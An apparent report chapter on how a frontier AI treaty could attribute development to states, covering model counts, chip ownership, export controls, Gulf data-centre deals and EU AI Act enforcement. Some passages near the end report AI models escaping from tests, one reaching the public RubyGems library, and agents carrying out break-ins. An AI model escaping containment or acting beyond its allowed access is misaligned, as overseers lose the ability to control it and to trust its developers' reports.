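Counting models gives China a larger share than counting compute does. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's database, lists 50 notable American models released in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. South Korea had five, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK had one each. The models in the database are chosen by hand, using criteria such as technical advances and citations, and most are probably too small for a frontier treaty to cover. Estimated training compute is more concentrated, and Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* attributes nearly all of it in the same database to the United States and China.

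Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so these tallies are not based on corporate nationality. Its separate ranking of organisations counts DeepMind's models under Google, which had 12 in 2025. If all 12 came from DeepMind and are included in the American total of 50, a treaty that counted them as British would reduce that total to 38. The treaty would also have to specify whether Hong Kong is separate from China.

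The list includes only two European models, which suggests that the company-nationality rule would require little of Europe at first. No Gulf state appears, but the chart covers only selected places, so Gulf developers may still have released notable models.

The rule removes a Gulf host's main objection to a territorial stock limit. OpenAI's work at Stargate UAE would count against the United States, leaving the Emirati allowance to Emirati developers such as G42. But the UAE would lose the authority over OpenAI that a territorial treaty might have given it. European hosts of American data centres would be in much the same position.

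A freeze would be worse for Europe and the Gulf. It would hold each state to the compute its own companies were already using, which would give both regions low limits just as they were trying to build up their own developers. A cap on the size of any single training run, the same for every company, would leave them more room to catch up.

### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

The United States can already act as a home state without a treaty, as it did with Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for the public (Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*).

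On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling the models for everyone to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not filter out foreign users at such short notice.

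The government was acting on a report of a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN learned that the report came from Amazon (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic objected that the technique revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needed an export licence. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds:

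- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it, since a customer sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules normally apply to handing over technology itself, such as source code, and BIS had advised three times since 2009 that remote access to software is not an export.

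The Commerce Department might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that people can also reverse engineer a program's object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay's argument is stronger, but it did little to help anyone who lost access. Anthropic complied the same day. Eleven days later, a customer with employees in Canada filed the lawsuit that the essay discusses.

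According to S&P Global, the department's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said such letters require no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which also review export licences.

On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Fried writes that Anthropic had reportedly agreed to strengthen safeguards and to give the government access to future frontier models before release.

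Foreign users lost two of the most capable models with no notice and no part in the decision. A French government advisory council said a "kill switch" had become real. American users lost the models too, so the first two weeks do not show that foreigners fared worse. Foreigners did fare worse in the last four days, when the US government restored access for a group of American organisations while users in other countries kept waiting.

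In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The United States would therefore gain little new authority from a treaty based on company nationality, but it would take on obligations for its developers that it does not have now. Importing countries are already exposed to US government decisions, so they would need the treaty to give them something more, such as advance notice of a suspension or a right to hear the reasons for it.

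### Changing a company's nationality

A company can create a new parent company abroad with far less physical work than moving a data centre, which takes years. It may have to pay taxes and persuade its investors, and its home government may try to stop it. If incorporation alone decided nationality, a developer could leave its chips, staff and customers where they were and still pass the burden to another state, perhaps one outside the treaty.

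In Barcelona Traction, the judges saw nothing unfair in founders bearing the risks of a country they had chosen for its tax or other advantages. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because founders who choose a country for its lax supervision get the advantages while much of the risk falls on other people.

One safeguard, found in the law of diplomatic protection, is to disregard where a company is incorporated if foreigners control it, it has no substantial business in that state, and its management and financial control are both in one other state. This would apply to an empty holding company but not to DeepMind, which would remain British because it does real work in London.

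The ultimate-parent test is harder to escape, but executives can move too. If Moonshot's founders set up a new parent company in Singapore and ran the business from there, Moonshot might no longer count as Chinese under a test based on the parent's headquarters. A treaty could keep attributing a company's development to its former home state for several years after such a move. China would then be responsible for a company it had lost much of its power over, which would give it a reason to stop the company from leaving.

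### Joint ventures and multinational teams

The half-American, half-Emirati venture in the table could count half against each state. As with a training run shared among host states, this split would work for a payment or a compute limit but not for a right to refuse a release. Counting the whole venture against both states would give each a reason to supervise it, but would count the same compute twice in the treaty's total.

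A majority test gives a single answer for a venture split 51 to 49, but a small sale of shares could reverse that answer. Using the venture's own headquarters may be more stable, as long as the treaty treats the venture as a subsidiary whenever one parent clearly controls it.

A similar problem arises when researchers in several countries work on one model. If DeepMind employees in London and California wrote the paper introducing a model, Stanford HAI would count the model once for Britain and once for the United States, while Poleg would give each country half of the training compute. Under the company-nationality rule, the model has one developer and one home state, wherever its researchers work. This rule is much simpler, but Britain could then have no responsibility for a model built by a team in London.

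A treaty should not attribute AI development by researchers' nationality, because a researcher's citizenship is weak evidence of which government can stop a training run. Nationality does matter in US export law, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. This is why the June order could cover Anthropic's own staff.

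### Models with published weights

K3's original training counts against China under this rule. If a Brazilian company trained the published weights further, that work would count against Brazil once the treaty treated it as new development. An abandoned US rule from January 2025 contains a possible threshold. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models built on published ones if the additional training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher (Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025)).

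Under a treaty with the same threshold, a company that started from an open model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations could add about 5 × 10^25 more before its own state became responsible. Like California's proposed spending threshold, this threshold would need an exception for changes that take little compute but remove a model's safeguards.

The home state also loses most of its control over a model when the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled, but Moonshot could not have withdrawn K3, even if the Chinese government had ordered it to.

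This limitation would affect China more than the United States if their companies keep their current practices. According to the Center for a New American Security, as quoted by Fried, at least seven Chinese developers have released highly capable open-weight models. China would be responsible for how its companies developed these models, but it could prevent their spread only by reviewing them before publication.

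## Counting by who owns the chips

The chip-ownership rule attributes AI chips to the state whose companies own them, wherever the chips are and whoever uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, so they would add very little to the American total. The United States would still have the largest total of any country, because the two developers rent from American companies.

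### From chip designer to user

Nvidia designs a chip and pays a manufacturer, usually Taiwan's TSMC, to make it. An assembler such as Dell or Supermicro builds it into a server. A cloud company such as Microsoft buys the server, puts it in a data centre and rents its computing power to a laboratory such as OpenAI, which uses it to train models and answer users' questions. Under the chip-ownership rule, only the company that bought the server counts.

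Google's chain is shorter because it designs its own AI chips, known as TPUs, and uses many of them itself. Other chains include an extra company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and then rents them to its own customers. The laboratory using those chips may never deal with the company that owns them.

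OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google. Both laboratories are reportedly interested in owning more of their hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026. Such a purchase would not change the American total, because the chips would pass from one American company to another.

### Ownership at the end of 2025

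Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the leading US hyperscalers.

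| Owner | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | About 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 46% (by subtraction) |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 24% (by subtraction) |

Some of the last group is also American. It includes xAI, now part of SpaceX, which had about 3% of the world's compute, and CoreWeave, which Epoch AI thinks probably owned more than xAI. Adding these two would put the American share above 75%, compared with 72% under the territorial rule. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, but a higher share by ownership is to be expected because American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad.

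Part of the remainder is in what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their own national interest. These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies seem to own most of this hardware, though, so a treaty body would still have to decide which state each company belongs to. This rule therefore raises the same difficulties over incorporation, headquarters and parent companies, but for cloud companies instead of laboratories.

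The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI counts smuggled chips separately, and adding its median estimate for them, roughly 3% of world compute, would raise China's share to about 8%. Excluding the rented chips is correct under this rule, because they belong to someone else. ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China, including rentals, would be about 14% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. China would therefore have good reason to prefer the chip-ownership rule to the company-nationality rule if the treaty limited compute.

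Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria and advises against using its figures to determine a company's assets. Rough judgments are good enough for its purpose, which is to show who controls the world's compute. A government close to its treaty limit would want a precise definition and would probably contest doubtful cases. The estimates rely mainly on chip vendors' reported revenue, so, like customs records, they can include chips that are not yet running.

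### Special-purpose companies and lenders

Large data centres cost so much that technology companies often share the expense with outside investors. They may set up a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one project, and lease the project from it. Epoch AI notes that some of xAI's data centres have joint owners and that Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will too.

Suppose an American laboratory and an Abu Dhabi fund set up such a company in Luxembourg. The fund puts up 80% of the money, the company buys the chips, and the laboratory leases all of them. The chips would count against Luxembourg if the treaty used the legal owner's place of registration, and against the UAE if it used the source of the money. Epoch AI's informal approach would probably assign them to the laboratory, and so to the United States.

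Debt can complicate this further. An American technology company may pledge a cluster it owns as collateral for a loan. If the company defaulted and a Japanese bank took possession of the chips, they would move from the American total to the Japanese one while still running in the same building.

The rule's greatest weakness is that companies could deliberately transfer ownership of chips to avoid a limit. An American hyperscaler near a national limit could sell a million H100-equivalents to a company in a state outside the treaty and rent them back the same day. The American total would fall by about 5% of world compute, while the hyperscaler's operations might not change. Leakage is harder under the territorial rule because it requires someone to build a data centre.

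A treaty could prevent this by treating a long-term tenant as the owner. The American export regulator, BIS, already does something similar in its rule against supplying chips "for" a company headquartered in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS interprets this to cover a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, even if another company owns the chips. If a treaty used the same test, a sale and leaseback would not change who the chips count against. But the chip-ownership rule would then work like the company-nationality rule wherever one tenant uses most of the computing power, and a data centre with three equal tenants would still count against its owner.

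### SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, and it later added capacity in the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice (HotHardware, *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*). Google followed in June, leasing about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029 for about $920 million a month (Tech Times, *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity*, 2026). By November the two tenants provided more than half of SpaceX's income (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026).

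Colossus 1 is in Memphis, and its owner and tenants are American, so Anthropic's use of it counts against the United States under the territorial, company-nationality and chip-ownership rules. If a Norwegian company owned the cluster, the chip-ownership rule would count Anthropic's use against Norway instead.

One advantage of counting by ownership is that the treaty body would have fewer changes to track, as long as chips changed owners less often than they changed tenants. If the owner were Norwegian and Anthropic gave notice, more than 200,000 chips could leave the American total within three months under the company-nationality rule, and return if another American laboratory rented them. Under the chip-ownership rule, they would stay in Norway's total throughout.

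An owner has a harder time saying what its chips are used for. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to ease the limits on paying customers, which is inference (Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*). A treaty that counted only development would leave those chips out. But SpaceX, as the owner, would have to rely on Anthropic's word, and might not find out if Anthropic later used some of the chips for training.

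### State-backed owners in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of Humain, and the oil company Aramco recently completed its purchase of the other 49% (EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026)). In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips. About 21,000 of them would be Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, with a combined capacity of 70 MW. Of that capacity, 50 MW is for an American client the companies did not name (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). The client's share works out to about 15,000 chips, which are due to start running in June 2027 if the parties reach final agreements.

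If Humain owns those chips, they count against Saudi Arabia even though an American company uses them. But Humain might not own them, because it wants a separate fund to finance its chips and other computing equipment. If the fund took outside investors, the treaty body would face the same questions as with the Luxembourg company.

Stargate UAE raises the same problem on a larger scale. G42's partners there include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, but that list doesn't show who owns the chips. If G42 owns them, all the computing that OpenAI does there counts as the UAE's. If Oracle owns them, it counts as the United States', and the UAE can provide the land and power without using any of its allowance.

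An Emirati company can also own chips in the United States. Core42, G42's cloud division, is expanding a site in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Any chips Core42 owns at these sites would count against the UAE, but only the American government could send inspectors.

The last column of the table is an inference from the definition of the rule.

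| Arrangement | Host state | Main user | State responsible under the chip-ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | United States | Anthropic | United States |
| Humain's 50 MW for a client | Saudi Arabia | Unnamed American company | Saudi Arabia, if Humain owns the chips |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | OpenAI | UAE if G42 owns the chips, United States if Oracle does |
| Core42's New York site | United States | Core42's customers | UAE, if Core42 owns the chips |

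A Gulf government facing a compute limit would do best to let American companies own the chips on its territory. That is awkward for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which set up G42 and Humain partly to own some of the AI industry themselves.

### Counting by where the chip comes from

A variant of the rule would count each chip against the state whose company designed it, regardless of who owns it now. Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and one Chinese company, Huawei. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, including many Nvidia chips, so at least about 95% would count against the United States. Those would include the H20s on which Moonshot runs K3. No American government would accept this variant if it came with a compute limit.

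The United States already claims authority over advanced chips after they are sold abroad. Its export law covers the first sale to a foreign buyer, re-export to a third country, and transfer to someone else in the same country. A Malaysian company that sells a server containing these chips to another company in Malaysia may therefore need a US licence. The November 2026 rule on remote access still applies when a chip is built into a foreign-made product. Holland & Knight points out that sellers can't rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small American component.

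A licence can also regulate what the buyer does after the sale. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, the Chinese recipient must screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The seller's shipments of a given product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. This cap limits how fast China's total could grow under the chip-ownership rule, and the United States can change it without asking any other government. Host governments could reasonably ask why they should take on treaty obligations for chips that another state already controls in this way.

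### The AI Diffusion Framework and its withdrawal

The most ambitious American attempt to use this power was the AI Diffusion Framework, the abandoned rule that also contained the threshold for model weights. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes its three tiers of countries. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes were effectively banned from buying them, and everyone else could buy them only up to set caps and under strict conditions. The framework split the EU's internal market because only some members were in the top tier.

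The framework also combined ownership with location by requiring American hyperscalers to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States. To check this, an official would have had to add up all the compute a company owned worldwide and then find out where it was. A treaty could use the same method, for example by making the owner's home state responsible for the total and each host state responsible for reporting the part on its territory.

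The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies mostly did not have to comply until 15 May (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework. BIS then promised a replacement, but in July 2026 Kessler told Congress there would be none, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access* (2026). The framework formally ended with the November 2026 rule.

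The administration made separate deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the same month that it dropped the framework. Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* that the UAE deal provided for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, while the Saudi deal consisted of over $80 billion in investments through agreements between companies. The security terms were still unsettled when she wrote.

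The November rule favours American owners in other countries as well. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and meets reporting requirements (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian one. If that continues, more of the chips in these countries will belong to American companies and count against the United States under the chip-ownership rule.

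### Current terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE's current terms come from a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, which the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out. Advanced chips going to the UAE still need a licence in general, but the following can receive them without one:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned corporations.
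- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If a company that rents computing power remotely counts as an end user, G42 could not import chips without a licence to serve Anthropic, which isn't listed. Other buyers can apply for a licence, and under the November rule BIS presumes that it will approve applications for the UAE. BIS also intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. The restrictions on data centres that serve Chinese companies still apply.

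Saudi Arabia's position is weaker than the UAE's. EnterpriseAM describes the UAE's access to American chips as the broadest in the Gulf, and The National notes that both countries' plans depend on American export approvals. Humain's expansion could therefore stall if Washington delayed those approvals, whatever allowance a treaty gave Saudi Arabia.

G42 and Core42 must either become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The July rule does not explain what becoming an American company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export-control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously. They suggested several possible meanings, and each would have a different effect on a treaty count:

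- If G42 only incorporated in an American state, its chips would move to the American total under an incorporation test but not under a headquarters test.
- If it sold a majority stake to an American company, its chips would move to the American total under an ultimate-parent test.
- If it put its most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board, the treaty body might have to divide the company in two.

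In all three cases the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi. Under a compute limit, the UAE might be glad not to have them counted in its total, but it would lose much of its authority over the company. American law enforcement can use a warrant to obtain data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. G42 offers its customers "sovereign AI", computing power that stays under their legal control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer. June Park of Singapore Management University expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status without restructuring G42.

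### What authority the host keeps

The United States can stop further shipments of chips to Abu Dhabi, but it cannot easily remove those already installed there. If the exemption lapsed in April 2027 and BIS refused further licences, G42 could keep running the hardware it had. It would still depend on OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle for much of the software on those machines, and it would need to replace the hardware as better chips appeared.

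The UAE's bargaining power comes largely from its money. It has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, and MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. G42's investors include Microsoft and the American private-equity firm Silver Lake, both of which have influence in Washington and would lose if G42's chip supply stopped. A poorer host, such as Indonesia, has no comparable way to pressure the United States.

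A chip-ownership treaty would make the UAE responsible for G42's chips while the United States still decided how many G42 could buy and on what terms. The UAE could therefore reasonably refuse a compute limit unless it got something in return. The most useful concession would be a US promise to grant export licences for chips within the UAE's treaty allowance and to add no new conditions after the chips had arrived. The United States would give up some of its power over chip supply, so it would probably want inspections of the Gulf data centres in exchange.

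## Counting by where the model is used

Under the deployment-market rule, ChatGPT's Indian users count towards India whether OpenAI trained the model in Texas or Abu Dhabi. A company cannot easily change this count, because it would have to move its customers, whereas it can change who owns its chips by selling them and leasing them back the same day.

Importing countries gain from this rule if a treaty uses it to assign authority over developers, and lose if a treaty uses it to assign the burden of development. In the first case, India would have authority over OpenAI because OpenAI sells there. In the second, India would carry part of the burden of OpenAI's training because Indians use the result.

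### What a sale means for the buyer's government

Suppose a Brazilian bank subscribes to an American model. Under the authority version, the Brazilian government could demand the developer's safety tests, ask about accidents and, if the answers were bad enough, bar the model from Brazil. The developer would do most of the work of complying. Under the burden version, the subscription would add a share of the model's training to Brazil's total. Brazil might then have less room for its own developers or owe money to a common fund, and it would gain no influence over the American company.

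The authority version also requires less information, because it depends only on whether the model is available in Brazil, while the burden version requires measuring how much of the model's use takes place there.

The case for the burden version is that customers help pay for development and get much of the benefit. Consumption-based carbon accounting rests on a similar idea. The rule is also hard to escape, since a developer that moves its data centre or its parent company still has the same users.

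An importing country has little control over how much development compute this rule attributes to it. If OpenAI doubled the compute it used for development and its customers stayed the same, the amount of OpenAI's compute attributed to each country where its models are used would double. A government could lower its country's amount only by getting its citizens to use the models less. The rule would also attribute part of American and Chinese companies' development to their foreign customers' countries, and that part would grow as the companies exported more.

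### How the EU reaches developers abroad

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to the authority version in force today. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time, wherever the provider is established. A company that trains a model in San Francisco or Beijing therefore comes under the Act when it offers the model to Europeans. Article 2 sets no minimum number of customers.

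At a later step, the Act puts heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission can add a model to this group based on criteria such as its number of users, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) and guidance from the European Commission describe further duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

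- They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.
- They must evaluate it, including by red teaming.
- They must assess and reduce its risks, which include cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of human control.
- They must document serious incidents and report them.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

A voluntary code of practice lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

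For many products, EU law also places duties on importers and distributors. The law firm Freshfields notes that these roles exist for AI systems, the products built on models, but not for general-purpose models. For those models, the regulator therefore has to deal with the developer or a foreign developer's EU representative.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also ask a provider to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

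The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, even if only a small part of its turnover came from Europe. The Commission can also fine a provider that doesn't properly supply the information it asks for.

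### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked how developers protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but according to Arab48 they included Chinese companies.

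On 6 November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). It also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

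All publicly reported enforcement up to early December consisted of such questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Later that month, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines.

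Even so, the EU has received information that most importing countries have not. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission about break-ins by their models before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An importing country without a comparable law would probably have learned of them from the news.

The reporting was incomplete, though. In May, OpenAI models had got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has admitted, as Soares describes, that OpenAI never filed the report the Act requires. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A right to be told is of limited use in such cases.

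Enforcement against American companies can also cause political conflict with the United States. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of consequences. A treaty could reduce this problem, because the United States would have accepted the market state's powers in advance. For the same reason, the United States would probably resist a clause granting those powers.

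### Whether smaller markets could do the same

Small states have more power over the local companies that deploy a model than over its foreign developer, partly because there are many such companies and the regulator can compete with any of them for staff. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, call the handful of states that can enforce digital rules abroad "regulatory oligarchs". They think other states could influence developers only by working together, especially in the bodies that write international technical standards, where each national standards organisation usually has one vote.

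A market state's main threat is to bar the model, which hurts its own people as well as the developer. A developer would lose a lot of money by leaving the EU but much less by leaving Kenya, so it has little reason to change a model for Kenya. Companies sometimes hold products back even from large markets. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold recount in *AI regulation* that Apple and Meta both declined to release some of their AI models in Europe, citing unpredictable regulation.

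They also describe how a company can comply with a market's rules while doing the contested work elsewhere. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then let Europeans search the scans. Because the copying happened outside Europe, Google avoided liability under European copyright law. AI developers have a similar opportunity, because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training abroad.

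Lancieri and colleagues therefore doubt that AI companies will adopt EU rules worldwide, as Apple did when it put the charging socket required by the EU on all its new iPhones. They wrote before the Commission had the power to fine model developers, and its record since August is too short to show whether they are right. Their argument is plausible because governments care much more about leading in AI than about charging sockets.

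A developer can also decide who gets access to a model. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners. The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so it might do better now. But the EU's market was far bigger than Britain's, and in this case that did not get the Commission access.

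A market state also cannot force anyone to supply it with a model. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, European law gave Europeans no way to keep using Fable 5.

For most importing countries, information would therefore be the most valuable part of the authority version. A treaty could give every market state the incident reports and evaluation results that developers now send to the AI Office. Developers would have to do little more than they already do for Europe, though sharing sensitive details with more governments would increase the risk of leaks. India or Kenya could then decide whether to allow a model in hospitals, for example, without threatening a ban.

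### How to divide a training run among its users

Under the burden version, a state's charge is the total compute used to develop a model multiplied by the state's share of the model's use:

charge = total development compute × (use in the state ÷ use worldwide)

The formula can be applied to a whole company. If OpenAI's development compute at the end of 2025 was 870,000 H100-equivalents, an illustrative figure, the formula would attribute 87,000 of them to a state with 10% of OpenAI's use.

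The result depends heavily on whether the treaty measures use by users, by tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or by the developer's revenue. India, for example, has a very large population and fairly low incomes, so its share of users is likely to be much higher than its share of revenue. The Indian shares in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Measure of use | Assumed Indian share | India's charge (H100-equivalents) |
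|---|---|---|
| Users | 12% | 104,400 |
| Tokens | 6% | 52,200 |
| Revenue | 2% | 17,400 |

With these shares, counting users would attribute six times as much AI development to India as counting revenue would. India would therefore prefer to count revenue, while a rich country with fewer but higher-paying customers would prefer to count users. The shares would also differ between companies. A company with many free users in India might have 12% of its users there, while one that mainly sells programming tools to American businesses might have very few. A single national share for all AI would hide these differences, so the treaty body would have to calculate shares separately for each developer.

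Counting users is the simplest method, but it counts a student who asks one question a week the same as an engineer who runs several AI agents all day. It also requires a definition of a user, because some people have two accounts, some families share one, and a company may cover a thousand employees with a single contract.

Token counts are closer to the amount of computing people use. But a long answer from a small model can contain more tokens than a short one from the most advanced model, so the treaty would have to weight tokens by model. Some models also split Hindi into more tokens than English for the same content, so an unadjusted count would attribute extra use to India.

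Revenue is arguably the best measure of how much a country's demand supports development, because a developer can spend it on the next model. But it leaves out free users, who may supply useful data and attract investors. Companies could also change which country their revenue is counted in. A developer could bill all its Asian customers through Singapore, much as Nvidia does for chips, and the treaty body would have to look beyond the invoices to find where the customers are.

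Even the address of the developer's customer may not show where a model is used. An Indian outsourcing company might use Claude to answer questions from customers of an American bank in New York. The company's staff are in India, but the bank's customers may live anywhere in the United States. Counting the use in India would attribute AI development to India on the basis of a service it exports.

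None of these measures shows how much training each country caused. The computing needed to answer questions grows with the number of questions, so it makes sense to divide it among the people who ask them. But training happens once and serves all users. If ChatGPT had never had any users in India, OpenAI could still have trained the same model with the same chips.

Suppose three countries use a model equally and each is assigned a third of the charge. If one bans the model, the other two are each assigned half, although neither has done anything and the training run ended long ago. The developer might respond to the lost sales by training a smaller model next time, but that effect would come later and be hard to measure.

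The Shapley value, a standard game-theory method for dividing a shared cost, doesn't solve the problem. It charges each participant the average amount they add to the cost by joining, taken over every possible order of joining. Since a training run costs the same for one participant as for a billion, the method divides the cost equally. India's share therefore reflects its many users if the participants are people, but equals Luxembourg's if they are states. The treaty's drafters would have to choose whether to count people or states on political grounds.

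### Free downloads and resale

Moonshot has no count of everyone who runs K3, and counting downloads wouldn't provide one. One company might download the files once and serve millions of customers, while a hobbyist might download them ten times and hardly use them.

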